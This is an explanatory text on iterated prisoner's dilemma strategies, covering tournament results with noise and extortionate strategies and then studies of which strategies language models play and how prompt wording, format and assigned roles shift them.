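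Noise changes the order in a full tournament as well. Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 percent chance of each move flipping. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and several programs from the middle of the table moved to the top. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, while Tit for Tat cooperated 70 percent and finished outside the top ten. Knight and colleagues say the comparison is not entirely fair, since many authors would have written their programs differently if the rules had mentioned noise.

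### Why extortion wins matches and loses tournaments

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* summarises a 2012 proof by William Press and Freeman Dyson that certain memory-one strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. Extortionate zero-determinant strategies keep their own surplus over the mutual-defection payoff P at a fixed multiple of the opponent's surplus. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that when the multiple is 1, the strategy amounts to Tit for Tat.

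Take a multiple of 3. One strategy that achieves it at the standard payoffs cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. In a long match it must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. It makes the first switch with probability 4/26 after CC and 13/26 after CD, and the second with probability 7/26 after DC. If CC, CD and DC stand for the shares of rounds with those outcomes, then

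4 × CC + 13 × CD = 7 × DC.

The extortioner's surplus over 1 point a round is 2 × CC − CD + 4 × DC, and the opponent's is 2 × CC + 4 × CD − DC. Given the balance above, the extortioner's surplus is always three times the opponent's. The opponent's strategy affects the size of the surpluses but not their ratio.

Against Always Cooperate, the extortioner averages 3.73 points a round and the opponent averages 1.91. An opponent who learns from experience might accept this, because 1.91 is still better than the 1 point from mutual defection. Tit for Tat copies the extortioner's previous move, so DC and CD must be equally common in the long run. The balance then holds only if the shares of CC, CD and DC are all zero, so the match ends in mutual defection at 1 point each. The extortioner also ends up with 1 point a round against Grudger and against a copy of itself.

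Matches like these greatly lower a strategy's score in a tournament. In a field made up only of Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat, a nice strategy averages 3 points a round. The extortioner would beat that average only if more than 73 percent of its opponents were unconditional cooperators. Even when it averages less, it never loses a long match by more than a few points.

When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, the zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. One of them, ZD-GTFT-2, won, but it is a generous variant rather than an extortionate one and cooperated 93 percent of the time. Imposing a relationship between payoffs can therefore help in a tournament, depending on which relationship the strategy imposes.

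### What winners had in common in thousands of tournaments

Researchers can rely less on a particular field by sampling many. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew random groups of 3 to 195 strategies from the Axelrod library. Each group played four tournaments: one of fixed length, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. This gave about 45,600 tournaments. For the main analysis they kept only those in which the chance of a flipped move and the chance of a match ending after each round were at most 0.1, which left 1,150 noisy tournaments, 1,134 with a random ending and 117 with both.

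No strategy did well in every type of tournament. In the standard ones, ten of the top fifteen were strategies that Harper and colleagues had earlier trained by automated search against others in the same library. They did well partly because they had been trained against potential opponents, although the groups were random, so no particular opponent was guaranteed. Tit for Tat didn't make the top fifteen in any type of tournament. In the 2020 version of the analysis, Glynatsi and Knight put its median position in standard tournaments about a third of the way down the table.

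The 2024 paper recommends five properties:

- Be nice when there is no noise or when matches are long.
- Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise.
- Be a little envious, which means being willing to outscore some opponents.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the field, in particular to how often the other entrants cooperate.

Being envious or clever goes against Axelrod's advice. Earlier work found that the trained strategies cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Extortionate strategies try to exploit every opponent. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that these strategies do badly because they can't return to mutual cooperation with an opponent that resists.

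The advice to adapt is based on the finding that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average entrant, except in tournaments with both noise and a random ending. This may explain Tit for Tat's early success, since copying its opponents gives it nearly the same cooperation rate as each of them. It may also explain why Tit for Two Tats does less well, since it keeps cooperating through too many defections. But this is only a correlation, and matching the average wouldn't be enough on its own. If the field cooperated 75 percent of the time, a player that cooperated at random at the same rate would match it, but responsive opponents would still punish that player's defections.

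The evidence on generosity is mixed. Across all strategies, those more likely to cooperate after being exploited tended to rank lower in every type of tournament, though the regression showed the smallest effect in noisy ones. Among winners, the chance of cooperating after being exploited tended towards one half, but another group of winners in standard tournaments hardly ever did so. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that a strategy should generally be more generous than Tit for Tat, except in short matches. Their figures for the winners support this more clearly than their regression does.

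Grudger placed 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament but did better in some others. It made the top fifteen in both types of tournament with a random ending. In the 2020 analysis, it came fourth across 5,661 noisy tournaments, but these included noise levels up to one half. As noise approaches that level, opponents' moves become nearly random whatever their strategies, so Grudger has less cooperation to lose by never forgiving. In the 2024 analysis, which limited noise to 0.1, Grudger finished outside the top fifteen for noisy matches of fixed length.

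## Which strategies do language models play when told only the rules?

When Pal and colleagues had five language models play each other in games of "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round of all fifteen games, so the games didn't show how the models respond to defection. When the researchers described a defection to each model and asked for its next move, the answers fitted five different strategies, none of them exactly Tit for Tat.

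### Why a cooperation rate doesn't name a strategy

Nice strategies all cooperate until someone defects, so a model with a cooperation rate of 100 percent could be playing Tit for Tat, Grudger, Always Cooperate, Forgiver or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

A slightly lower cooperation rate is not much more informative. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds without knowing how long the game would last. They could message each other, and they cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time. Unconditional cooperators that occasionally defect by mistake could produce such a rate, and so could pairs of Grudgers if most pairs never defected and a few ended up defecting for good.

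Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 180 people play against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and another 54 play against each other. They counted the rounds that came after a defection in the same game, because only those rounds can distinguish the nice strategies from one another. When people and the model couldn't talk, these made up 46.5 percent of rounds. When they could chat before the first round, people defected much less and the share fell to 15.8 percent.

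GPT-5.2's estimated strategy also changed with chat before the game. Without chat, the model looked like a Tit for Tat player 90 percent of the time. With chat, the estimate was 47 percent Tit for Tat and 43 percent Grudger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the shift to the different histories the model faced and don't claim that its strategy changed.

### How to find out which strategy a model plays

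**Asking for each reply.** Pal and colleagues make up for the lack of defections by describing invented ones in their prompts, which lets them measure all five numbers of a memory-one strategy. The main drawback is that the model doesn't know what led to the outcome. If the prompt says that the model defected while the other player cooperated, the defection could have been retaliation or an unprovoked attack, and a sensible player might respond differently to each.

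Researchers can also let a model play whole matches and count how often it cooperates after each outcome. According to Pal and colleagues, Payne and Alloui-Cros did this in 2025 with models that had access to up to 20 earlier rounds. Each cooperation rate averages over many different histories, and the average depends on the opponent.

Tit for Two Tats shows how misleading this can be. It defects only after two defections in a row, so its reply to a CD round (it cooperated, the opponent defected) depends on what the opponent did in the round before that. Against an opponent who cooperates at random half the time, it cooperates after two thirds of its CD rounds. If the opponent cooperates at random 90 percent of the time, the figure is 91 percent. From these figures alone, it would look like Generous Tit for Tat with varying generosity, even though it is deterministic.

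The choice of opponents also limits which strategies the counts can distinguish. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) pairs four models with Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect and a random player, for ten rounds each. Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate never defect against a model that never defects first. Against Always Defect, a model playing Tit for Tat and one playing Grudger both cooperate once and then defect for the rest of the game. Only games against the random player can therefore distinguish Tit for Tat from Grudger.

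**Fitting a mixture of strategies.** Economists who study human players mostly use the strategy frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researcher first picks a list of candidate strategies. For each candidate, one works out which moves it would have made given what actually happened in the match, and counts how many of the player's moves agree. The method assumes that a player follows one strategy but makes the wrong move with probability γ in each round. If a player's moves agree with strategy k in m rounds and disagree in n rounds, the likelihood of those moves under k is

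P(k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^n.

The researcher doesn't know which strategy each player uses, so each candidate also gets a share π_k, and the shares add up to 1. The likelihood of one player's moves is the sum of π_k × P(k) over all candidates. The researcher estimates the shares and the error rate by maximising the sum of these log-likelihoods over all players.

Suppose an opponent defects only in round 3 of a six-round game, and the player defects only in round 4. All six of the player's moves match Tit for Tat. Always Cooperate would have cooperated in round 4, and Grudger would have defected in rounds 5 and 6.

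| Candidate | Disagreements | Likelihood at γ = 0.03 | Likelihood at γ = 0.165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 0.026 | 0.067 |
| Grudger | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

The two error rates are Anwar and Georgalos's estimates for GPT-5.2 and for its human opponents when they couldn't chat. For a player as consistent as GPT-5.2, these six moves make Tit for Tat about 32 times as likely as Always Cooperate. For a typical human player the ratio is only 5, so researchers need many more rounds to be equally sure.

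The method can only find strategies that are on its list. Anwar and Georgalos list Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grudger, Tit for Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and T2, which punishes for two rounds. They leave out Forgiver, so the method would classify a Forgiver player as Tit for Tat in a match like this one. Adding Forgiver to the list would not distinguish the two here, because both would have made the same six moves and so would have the same likelihood.

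*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) has a similar weakness. It uses machine-learning classifiers trained on noisy play by Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but not Grudger, so they have to give a Grudger player some other label. The models it studied include GPT-4o, whose answers to Pal and colleagues fit Grudger perfectly.

### What five models answered

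Pal and colleagues published their results in January 2026. Using the standard payoffs and the neutral L-and-R prompt, they collected 50 answers from each model in each of the five situations, for a total of 1,250. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for four of the models, and ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated. The model's own move comes first in each pair.

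| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Noisy Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grudger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous Tit for Tat |

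The models largely agreed in three of the five situations. They opened with cooperation in 241 of 250 answers, and all nine exceptions came from Gemini. After mutual cooperation, they always cooperated. After CD, four models always defected, and Llama defected about three times out of four.

The models differ in what they do after they defect. When the opponent cooperated in that round (DC), cooperation counts range from 0 for GPT-4o to 50 for Claude. GPT-4o and Gemini keep defecting, while Claude and Llama return to cooperation. When both players defected (DD), the counts again range from 0 to 50, but the models rank differently, since Llama cooperates only about half the time and GPT-5 always does.

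To match Tit for Tat, a model would have to cooperate after DC (it defected and its opponent cooperated) and defect after DD (both defected). No model did both. GPT-4o defected in both cases, and Claude cooperated in both. Llama came closest, cooperating 49% of the time after DC and 28% after DD, but it still cooperated too often after DD.

Only Claude and GPT-4o fit their labels exactly, and the other labels are matters of judgement. Gemini cooperated after 42 percent of rounds in which both players defected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 56 percent. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift always cooperates after such rounds and Grudger never does, so 42 percent is slightly nearer to Grudger. Pal and colleagues say they apply their 50 percent cut-off flexibly, and in another experiment they label a Gemini result with the same 42 percent as close to Grudger. "Noisy Win-Stay, Lose-Shift" is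 therefore a loose description of Gemini's default.

Llama also only partly fits its label, Generous Tit for Tat. That strategy depends only on the opponent's last move, so it cooperates with the same probability after CD and DD. Llama cooperated 26 percent of the time after CD and 56 percent after DD, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so its own last move affects how often it cooperates after the opponent defects.

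### How good are these strategies against an exploiter?

Pal and colleagues checked whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium when it plays a copy of itself, meaning that no opponent could earn more against it than the copy does. All five strategies are equilibria if the game never ends, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama are if it lasts 100 rounds on average.

In Claude's case, the reason is that Forgiver cooperates in every second round against an opponent who always defects, so that opponent gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first in each pair, so defecting earns slightly more if the game might stop between the two rounds. With a continuation probability of 0.99, the defector averages (5 + 0.99)/(1 + 0.99), or about 3.01 points a round. GPT-5 has the same problem because it also defects after CD and cooperates after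 DD.

A gain this small gives the opponent hardly any reason to defect. Claude loses far more, averaging only half a point a round in such a match, while GPT-4o's strategy averages almost one point.

The strategies would also respond differently to an accidental defection. Two Forgiver players would take turns defecting, as two Tit for Tat players do, while two copies of GPT-4o's strategy would get stuck in mutual defection, as any two Grudgers would.

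### Do isolated answers match play over a longer history?

The fifty answers in each situation show that a model responds consistently to one particular prompt, but it might respond differently to a slightly different prompt or in a match where it has more information.

Some models' answers changed when the prompt changed slightly. In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues told the model what happened in round 1 and asked for its move in round 2. The information was nearly the same as in the baseline, except that it now included the fact that there were no earlier rounds. Gemini's count after mutual defection fell from 21 to 4, and Llama's rose from 28 to 50. Claude and GPT-4o gave the same answers as before.

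Claude's answers changed a great deal when the same experiment described two previous rounds. In the baseline, it always cooperated after DC. With two rounds in the prompt, it cooperated after DC in all 50 answers if the round before had been CD, and in none of the 50 otherwise. In the CD case, its defection was retaliation, and it then cooperated again. If it had defected right after mutual cooperation, it kept defecting. Forgiver would cooperate in both cases.

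The table shows how this affects a match against the same opponent as before, who defects only in rounds 3 and 4. It lists each model's moves in rounds 4 to 6, using the model's most frequent answer at each step. All the models cooperate in rounds 1 to 3.

| Model | Moves based on one-round answers | Moves based on two-round answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | D C C | D D D |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | D D D | D D D |
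| GPT-4o | D D D | D D D |
| GPT-5 | D C C | D D D |
| Llama 3.3 70B | D C C | C D C |

In this match Forgiver plays D C C, Tit for Tat plays D D C and Grudger plays D D D. With two rounds in the prompt, four of the five models make Grudger's moves. Llama makes the moves of Tit for Two Tats, since it usually cooperates after one defection but not after two. Claude chose the same move in every answer at each step, so chance can't explain the difference between its two rows of moves. GPT-5 was less consistent and cooperated in 16 of 50 answers in round 5.

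When the prompt contains two rounds, Claude returns to cooperation immediately after a single defection by the opponent or two consecutive rounds of mutual defection, so it is not a Grudger. These answers don't fit Forgiver either. That label describes how Claude answers when the prompt contains only one round, which doesn't happen in a normal match after round 2.

GPT-4o gave the most stable answers of the five models. It hardly ever cooperated after any defection in the previous round, whatever had happened in earlier rounds.

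Two rounds are still much less than a full match. The ten-round matches between models could have settled the question, but no model defected in the condition without a known ending, so those matches don't show how models respond to defection. A related game provides some evidence that more history changes how a model reasons. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports reasoning by Meta's Llama 4 Scout in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player can gain by undercutting the other's claim. With a short history, the model considered whether the opponent would retaliate in the next round, but with 80 rounds, it summarized the record as stable cooperation and named Tit for Tat.

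### What models have done in whole matches

The earliest well-known result comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). As Pal and colleagues summarise it, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models played six families of two-player games, ten rounds at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating but never cooperated again once the opponent had defected. It did the same when the researchers renamed the moves or replaced points with dollars or coins. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it would resume cooperating.

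This is how Grudger behaves, and it matches GPT-4o's later answers to Pal and colleagues. However, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would respond to a single defection in the same way. GPT-4o's answers after mutual defection rule out Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the baseline, but that evidence is about a later model.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds, repeating each game 100 times. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which varied from 0 to 1 across games. The prompt gave the models the goal of getting the most points "in the long run", so the experiment does not quite measure their default strategies. Before looking at strategies, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game by asking them about the payoffs, past moves and running totals. The models answered most kinds of question correctly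 80 to 100 percent of the time.

They also tested how much history to give the models. A player facing an opponent who always defects should soon stop cooperating, but Llama 2 did worse at this when it had the full history. According to Pal and colleagues, it began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50, even though its opponent had defected in every round.

Random opponents are a good way to identify strategies, as long as their cooperation rate varies. The next table gives the expected number of rounds, out of 100, in which a player would cooperate against three such opponents.

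| Strategy | Opponent cooperates 90% | Opponent cooperates 70% | Opponent cooperates 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forgiver | 91.0 | 77.1 | 66.9 |
| Tit for Tat | 90.1 | 70.3 | 50.5 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 52.5 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Grudger | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Each strategy has a different pattern across the three columns, but no single column is enough to tell them all apart. Tit for Tat is almost the same as Forgiver in the first column and identical to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the last.

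Fontana and colleagues found that none of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were very forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated, which matches Grudger's row. Anwar and Georgalos report a similar result from an experiment in 2023, in which Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play each other and found mostly unconditional cooperation and Tit for Tat.

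Llama 3's behaviour looks like the opposite of Llama 3.3's in the baseline of Pal and colleagues, where Llama 3.3 was the most forgiving model after an opponent defected. The two experiments used different model versions and temperatures, but the stated goal may matter at least as much, since Llama 3.3 also played Grudger when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points.

### GPT-5.2 against human opponents

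Anwar and Georgalos provide the most detailed estimate for a recent model. They ran sessions between March and June 2026 with the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.8. In the condition without chat, 54 people each played seven games against the model, which had no memory of earlier games.

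GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of these games. Cooperation broke down in 64 percent of them, and the human player defected first in nearly all of those cases. The model defected first in 0.4 percent. It almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in around 60 percent of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. Tit for Tat could easily have produced the same behavior, because the games lasted only five rounds on average and many people kept defecting.

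The fitted mixture was 90.3 percent Tit for Tat, 7.5 percent Grudger and 2.3 percent T2. Forgiver wasn't among the candidate strategies, but it is unlikely to be the one actually played, because it never defects twice in a row. Generous Tit for Tat is harder to rule out. A player who forgives one defection in twenty would differ from Tit for Tat so rarely that the estimated 3 percent error rate could account for much of the difference.

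In its baseline answers, GPT-5 instead always cooperated after mutual defection. The newer version may play differently. But when Pal and colleagues showed GPT-5 two rounds, and it had been exploited in the earlier one, it cooperated after mutual defection 16 times, down from 50. So part of the gap between the two models could come from how much history they had.

The experiment also differs from a bare description of the rules in its payoffs, stated continuation probability and human opponents, among other things. The result is a default disposition in the strict sense only if the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation begins, set no goal beyond scoring points.

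Research on strategies lags well behind model releases. GPT-5.2 is the newest model with a fitted strategy in this work, and no comparable estimate exists for a model from the second half of 2026. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), one of the latest studies with fixed opponents, uses a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in 2025.

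### How do people play?

People in laboratory games mostly use a few simple strategies. In the earlier experiments that Fontana and colleagues summarise, the most common were Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grudger. When another round is unlikely and the temptation payoff is far above the reward for cooperation, 70 to 90 percent of strategies are closest to Always Defect. When the game is likely to continue and the two payoffs are closer together, people forgive more and Tit for Tat accounts for a larger share.

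Anwar and Georgalos give figures for people and for a model in the same game:

| Strategy | People against GPT-5.2, no chat | People against people, chat every round | GPT-5.2 against people, no chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 40.2% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Grudger | 40.0% | 28.3% | 7.5% |
| Tit for Tat | 9.4% | 39.5% | 90.3% |
| Always Cooperate | 5.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0% |
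| T2 | 0% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

People knew that their opponent was an AI, so the first column is not a clean measure of how they play by default. The experiment never had people play each other without chat. People's play changed with practice. In the games without chat, both players cooperated in 34 percent of rounds over the first three games and in 52 percent over the last three.

The percentages also mean different things for people and for models. Among people, 40 percent Always Defect means that roughly two in five played that way. GPT-5.2 is a single player, so its 7.5 percent Grudger means that some of its games looked more like Grudger than Tit for Tat. Gemini is also a single player, and it opened cooperatively 41 times out of 50.

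We learn less about strategies from other comparisons with people. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives models the same protocol as human players but mainly compares how often models and people cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses games of 100 rounds and tells the model to maximise its payoff, whereas a default strategy is one the model plays without being given a goal.

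People and models differ most clearly in the first round, where strategies don't have to be estimated. Without chat, 50 to 65 percent of people opened by cooperating, depending on which of the seven games they played. GPT-5.2 did so at least 98 percent of the time, and the five models in the baseline of Pal and colleagues did so in 96 percent of their answers. Always Defect was the most common strategy among people who couldn't chat, but it fitted none of those five models and no measurable share of GPT-5.2's games.

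## How much does the wording of the prompt change the strategy?

Adding one sentence to a prompt can turn a model that always opens with cooperation into one that always defects. Pal and colleagues repeated their baseline experiment nine times, each time adding a different sentence after the line that defines the final reward as total points. They kept the neutral letters and again collected 50 answers in each of the five situations. Four of the added sentences are competitive, four are cooperative, and one, "Play like a pro", could be read either way.

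### Nine added sentences

The table gives the strategy closest to each model's answers.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Grudger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect |
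| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always Defect | Nearly Always Defect | Nearly Always Defect | Noisy Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Grudger |
| "Think about winning." | Always Defect | Nearly Always Defect | Always Defect | Between Grudger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Grudger |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grudger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Always Cooperate | Between Forgiver and Always Cooperate | Forgiver |
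| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Nearly Always Cooperate | Between Forgiver and Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Nearly Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Forgiver |

"Maximize your own number of points" is the most informative of these because it adds almost nothing to the baseline prompt, which already says that the reward is the total number of points. Yet with this sentence added, Claude went from cooperating in all 50 first rounds to cooperating in none, and it defected in the other four situations too. Gemini and GPT-4o also stopped opening with cooperation. They cooperated only after mutual cooperation, in 12 and 15 out of 50 answers respectively.

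GPT-5 and Llama remained nice. GPT-5 changed only its replies after its own defections. It cooperated 16 times instead of 27 when the opponent had cooperated, and 38 times instead of 50 when both players had defected. Llama kept its first move and its reply to mutual cooperation but stopped forgiving.

Telling Claude to maximise points would often lower its score. Two copies of Claude given this instruction would defect in every round and earn 10 points each over ten rounds, compared with 30 at baseline. Against Llama with the same instruction, Claude would get 5 points in round 1 and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14.

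The word "maximize" isn't enough to cause this, because every model opened with cooperation in all 50 answers when the sentence also mentioned the other player's welfare. The system prompt may also have strengthened the effect of the added sentences. Pal and colleagues set it to "Follow specified goals" in every condition, so a model could treat an added sentence as the goal to follow. They didn't test the sentences without that instruction.

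Llama's answers show that a sentence can also have an effect unrelated to its meaning. At baseline, Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 after being exploited. All nine sentences lowered this number, including the cooperative ones. It fell to 4 with "do not exploit" and to 0 with "Be a saint".

Some of these effects are larger than the differences between models at baseline. After mutual cooperation, the models didn't differ at baseline, but the instruction to maximise points reduced the number of cooperative answers by 35 to 50 in three of them. In the first round, the baseline counts differed by at most 9, and the same instruction reduced the counts for those three models by 41 to 50. After a model had been exploited, the baseline counts differed by at most 13, while "Be a saint" raised the counts for four models by 50. After a model's own defection, the baseline counts ranged from 0 to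 50, so no sentence in the prompt could have had a larger effect than the choice of model.

A study that tells models to maximise their score therefore measures a different default from one that only describes how points accrue. Claude Sonnet 4 would look like Forgiver in one study and Always Defect in the other. Researchers can't correct for the instruction by assuming that it always lowers cooperation, because GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation when given it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* used a prompt telling the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points over all rounds", and one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, still cooperated in every round.

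### Changing only the format

Pal and colleagues' sentences change what the prompt asks for. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, published in October 2026, describes a more demanding test, an audit that changes only how the prompt presents the request. It covered four models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each match lasted ten rounds at the standard payoffs, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers varied the format of the model's persona (a short description of who it is supposed to be), the wording of the game's rules, and the layout of the record of earlier rounds.

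The October paper extends a May position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Both use the same simulation settings and are effectively two versions of one study, so the similar figures in the May paper are not a replication.

The persona always described a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, so none of the results shows a default disposition in the sense used here. The persona was formatted as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table. The next table gives changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

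| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | (−1.2) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Persona: list to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | (−0.3) | (−6.3) |
| Rules: standard to moral wording | +19.3 | (+0.8) | (−9.0) | +2.2 |
| Rules: standard to risk wording | (+4.7) | +3.3 | (−7.5) | −6.7 |
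| History: largest change, either direction | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds when the prompt was a paragraph and 23.0 percent when it was a list. The wording also differs slightly, though. The paragraph first describes the model as a strategic participant, while the list consists of commands such as "Maximize your long-term payoff".

The comparison between the list and the table is cleaner, because both contain the same four phrases and the table only adds headings such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 74 points higher with the table than with the list, and Claude Haiku's was 63 points higher. The meaning of the headings does not obviously explain these differences.

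Part of the change could come from how the program handled answers. If it couldn't read a model's move after one retry, it recorded a defection. A format that led to more unreadable answers would therefore make the model look less cooperative.

Cooperation rates may also shift between parts of the same study. When the researchers compared wordings of the rules using the paragraph persona, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate rose by 19.3 points, so it was at most 80.7 percent with the standard wording. With the same persona elsewhere in the study, the rate was 98.2 percent. Either the rest of the prompt differed, or the rate varies a lot between batches of runs.

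For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, changing the prompt from a paragraph to a list had a larger effect than switching models. Claude Haiku's cooperation rate fell by 77.7 points, so it was at least 77.7 percent with the paragraph, within 21 points of GPT-5.2's rate. With the list it was at most 22.3 percent, within about 23 points of GPT-5.2's. Similar limits for Gemini and DeepSeek are too wide to be useful. But DeepSeek's rate hardly changed while GPT-5.2's fell by 75 points, so the gap between those two models changed by about 74 points. A ranking of models by cooperation would depend on which format the researchers chose.

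### Naming the game

A model's training data may include a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so naming the game in the prompt could lead the model to play a strategy described there. In the October audit, only the standard wording includes the name. The moral wording omits it but also replaces "Defect" with an option to exploit the other person for personal gain. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often with the moral wording, but the experiment can't separate the effect of omitting the name from the effect of changing the label.

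The risk wording keeps the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it comes closer to testing the name alone. It changed cooperation by less than 8 points in every model. However, it also calls cooperating safer and defecting riskier, which is misleading because a cooperator can end up with 0 points, while a defector always gets at least 1. No experiment here changes only the name. This description might have cancelled out a large effect of removing the name, but if it didn't, the name does not have a large effect on these four models.

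### Assigning a role

Telling a model to play a character can change its strategy, especially if the character has a goal. Pal and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 fifteen roles, such as a ruthless equities trader and a community organiser. The model played against Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat. It cooperated most in altruistic roles, followed by cooperative, control, selfish and competitive ones. The role descriptions largely state how the character treats other people, so this mostly shows that the model followed them.

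*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used roles that leave more to the model. The roles were 20 short biographies of fictional Portuguese people, including a forgiving psychology student and a car salesman who thinks about his own financial gain. Four small open models played each character in 15-round matches with the standard payoffs. Each character's partner was GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt told it to talk naturally but gave it no strategy. The two chatted in Portuguese before each move.

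Both players cooperated in about 74 percent of rounds. Characters the researchers classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, while those classed as analytical or self-interested exploited their partner most often. The analytical group had only two characters, one of whom loves taking risks, so its results are weak evidence about analytical people in general.

How much the roles mattered depended on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated in every round of most matches, while the two Gemma models varied more. We can't tell from matches without a defection whether a role changed how the model would respond to one.

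Leon and colleagues did assign strategies to the more varied matches, but their published rule applies the Grudger label too easily. A player counts as Grudger if they cooperate in the first round and, after one of the partner's defections, never cooperate again. If the partner defects in the last round, the player has no later chance to cooperate, so any player who opened with cooperation and defected at least once counts as Grudger.

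Telling a model to answer as a human is another way of giving it a role. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* told five small open models to act as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". With the same partner throughout, Qwen cooperated in 100 percent of rounds, Gemma in 93 percent and Phi in 28 percent, while people in an earlier experiment averaged 56 percent. The instruction evidently didn't make the models play alike or like people. The paper didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it changed their play.

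### Describing the opponent

A model's beliefs about its opponent should affect how it responds to a defection. GPT-4 was willing to forgive once Akata and colleagues told it that the other player could make mistakes. This is the clearest evidence here that a fact about the opponent, with no new goal or role, can change which strategy a model appears to play.

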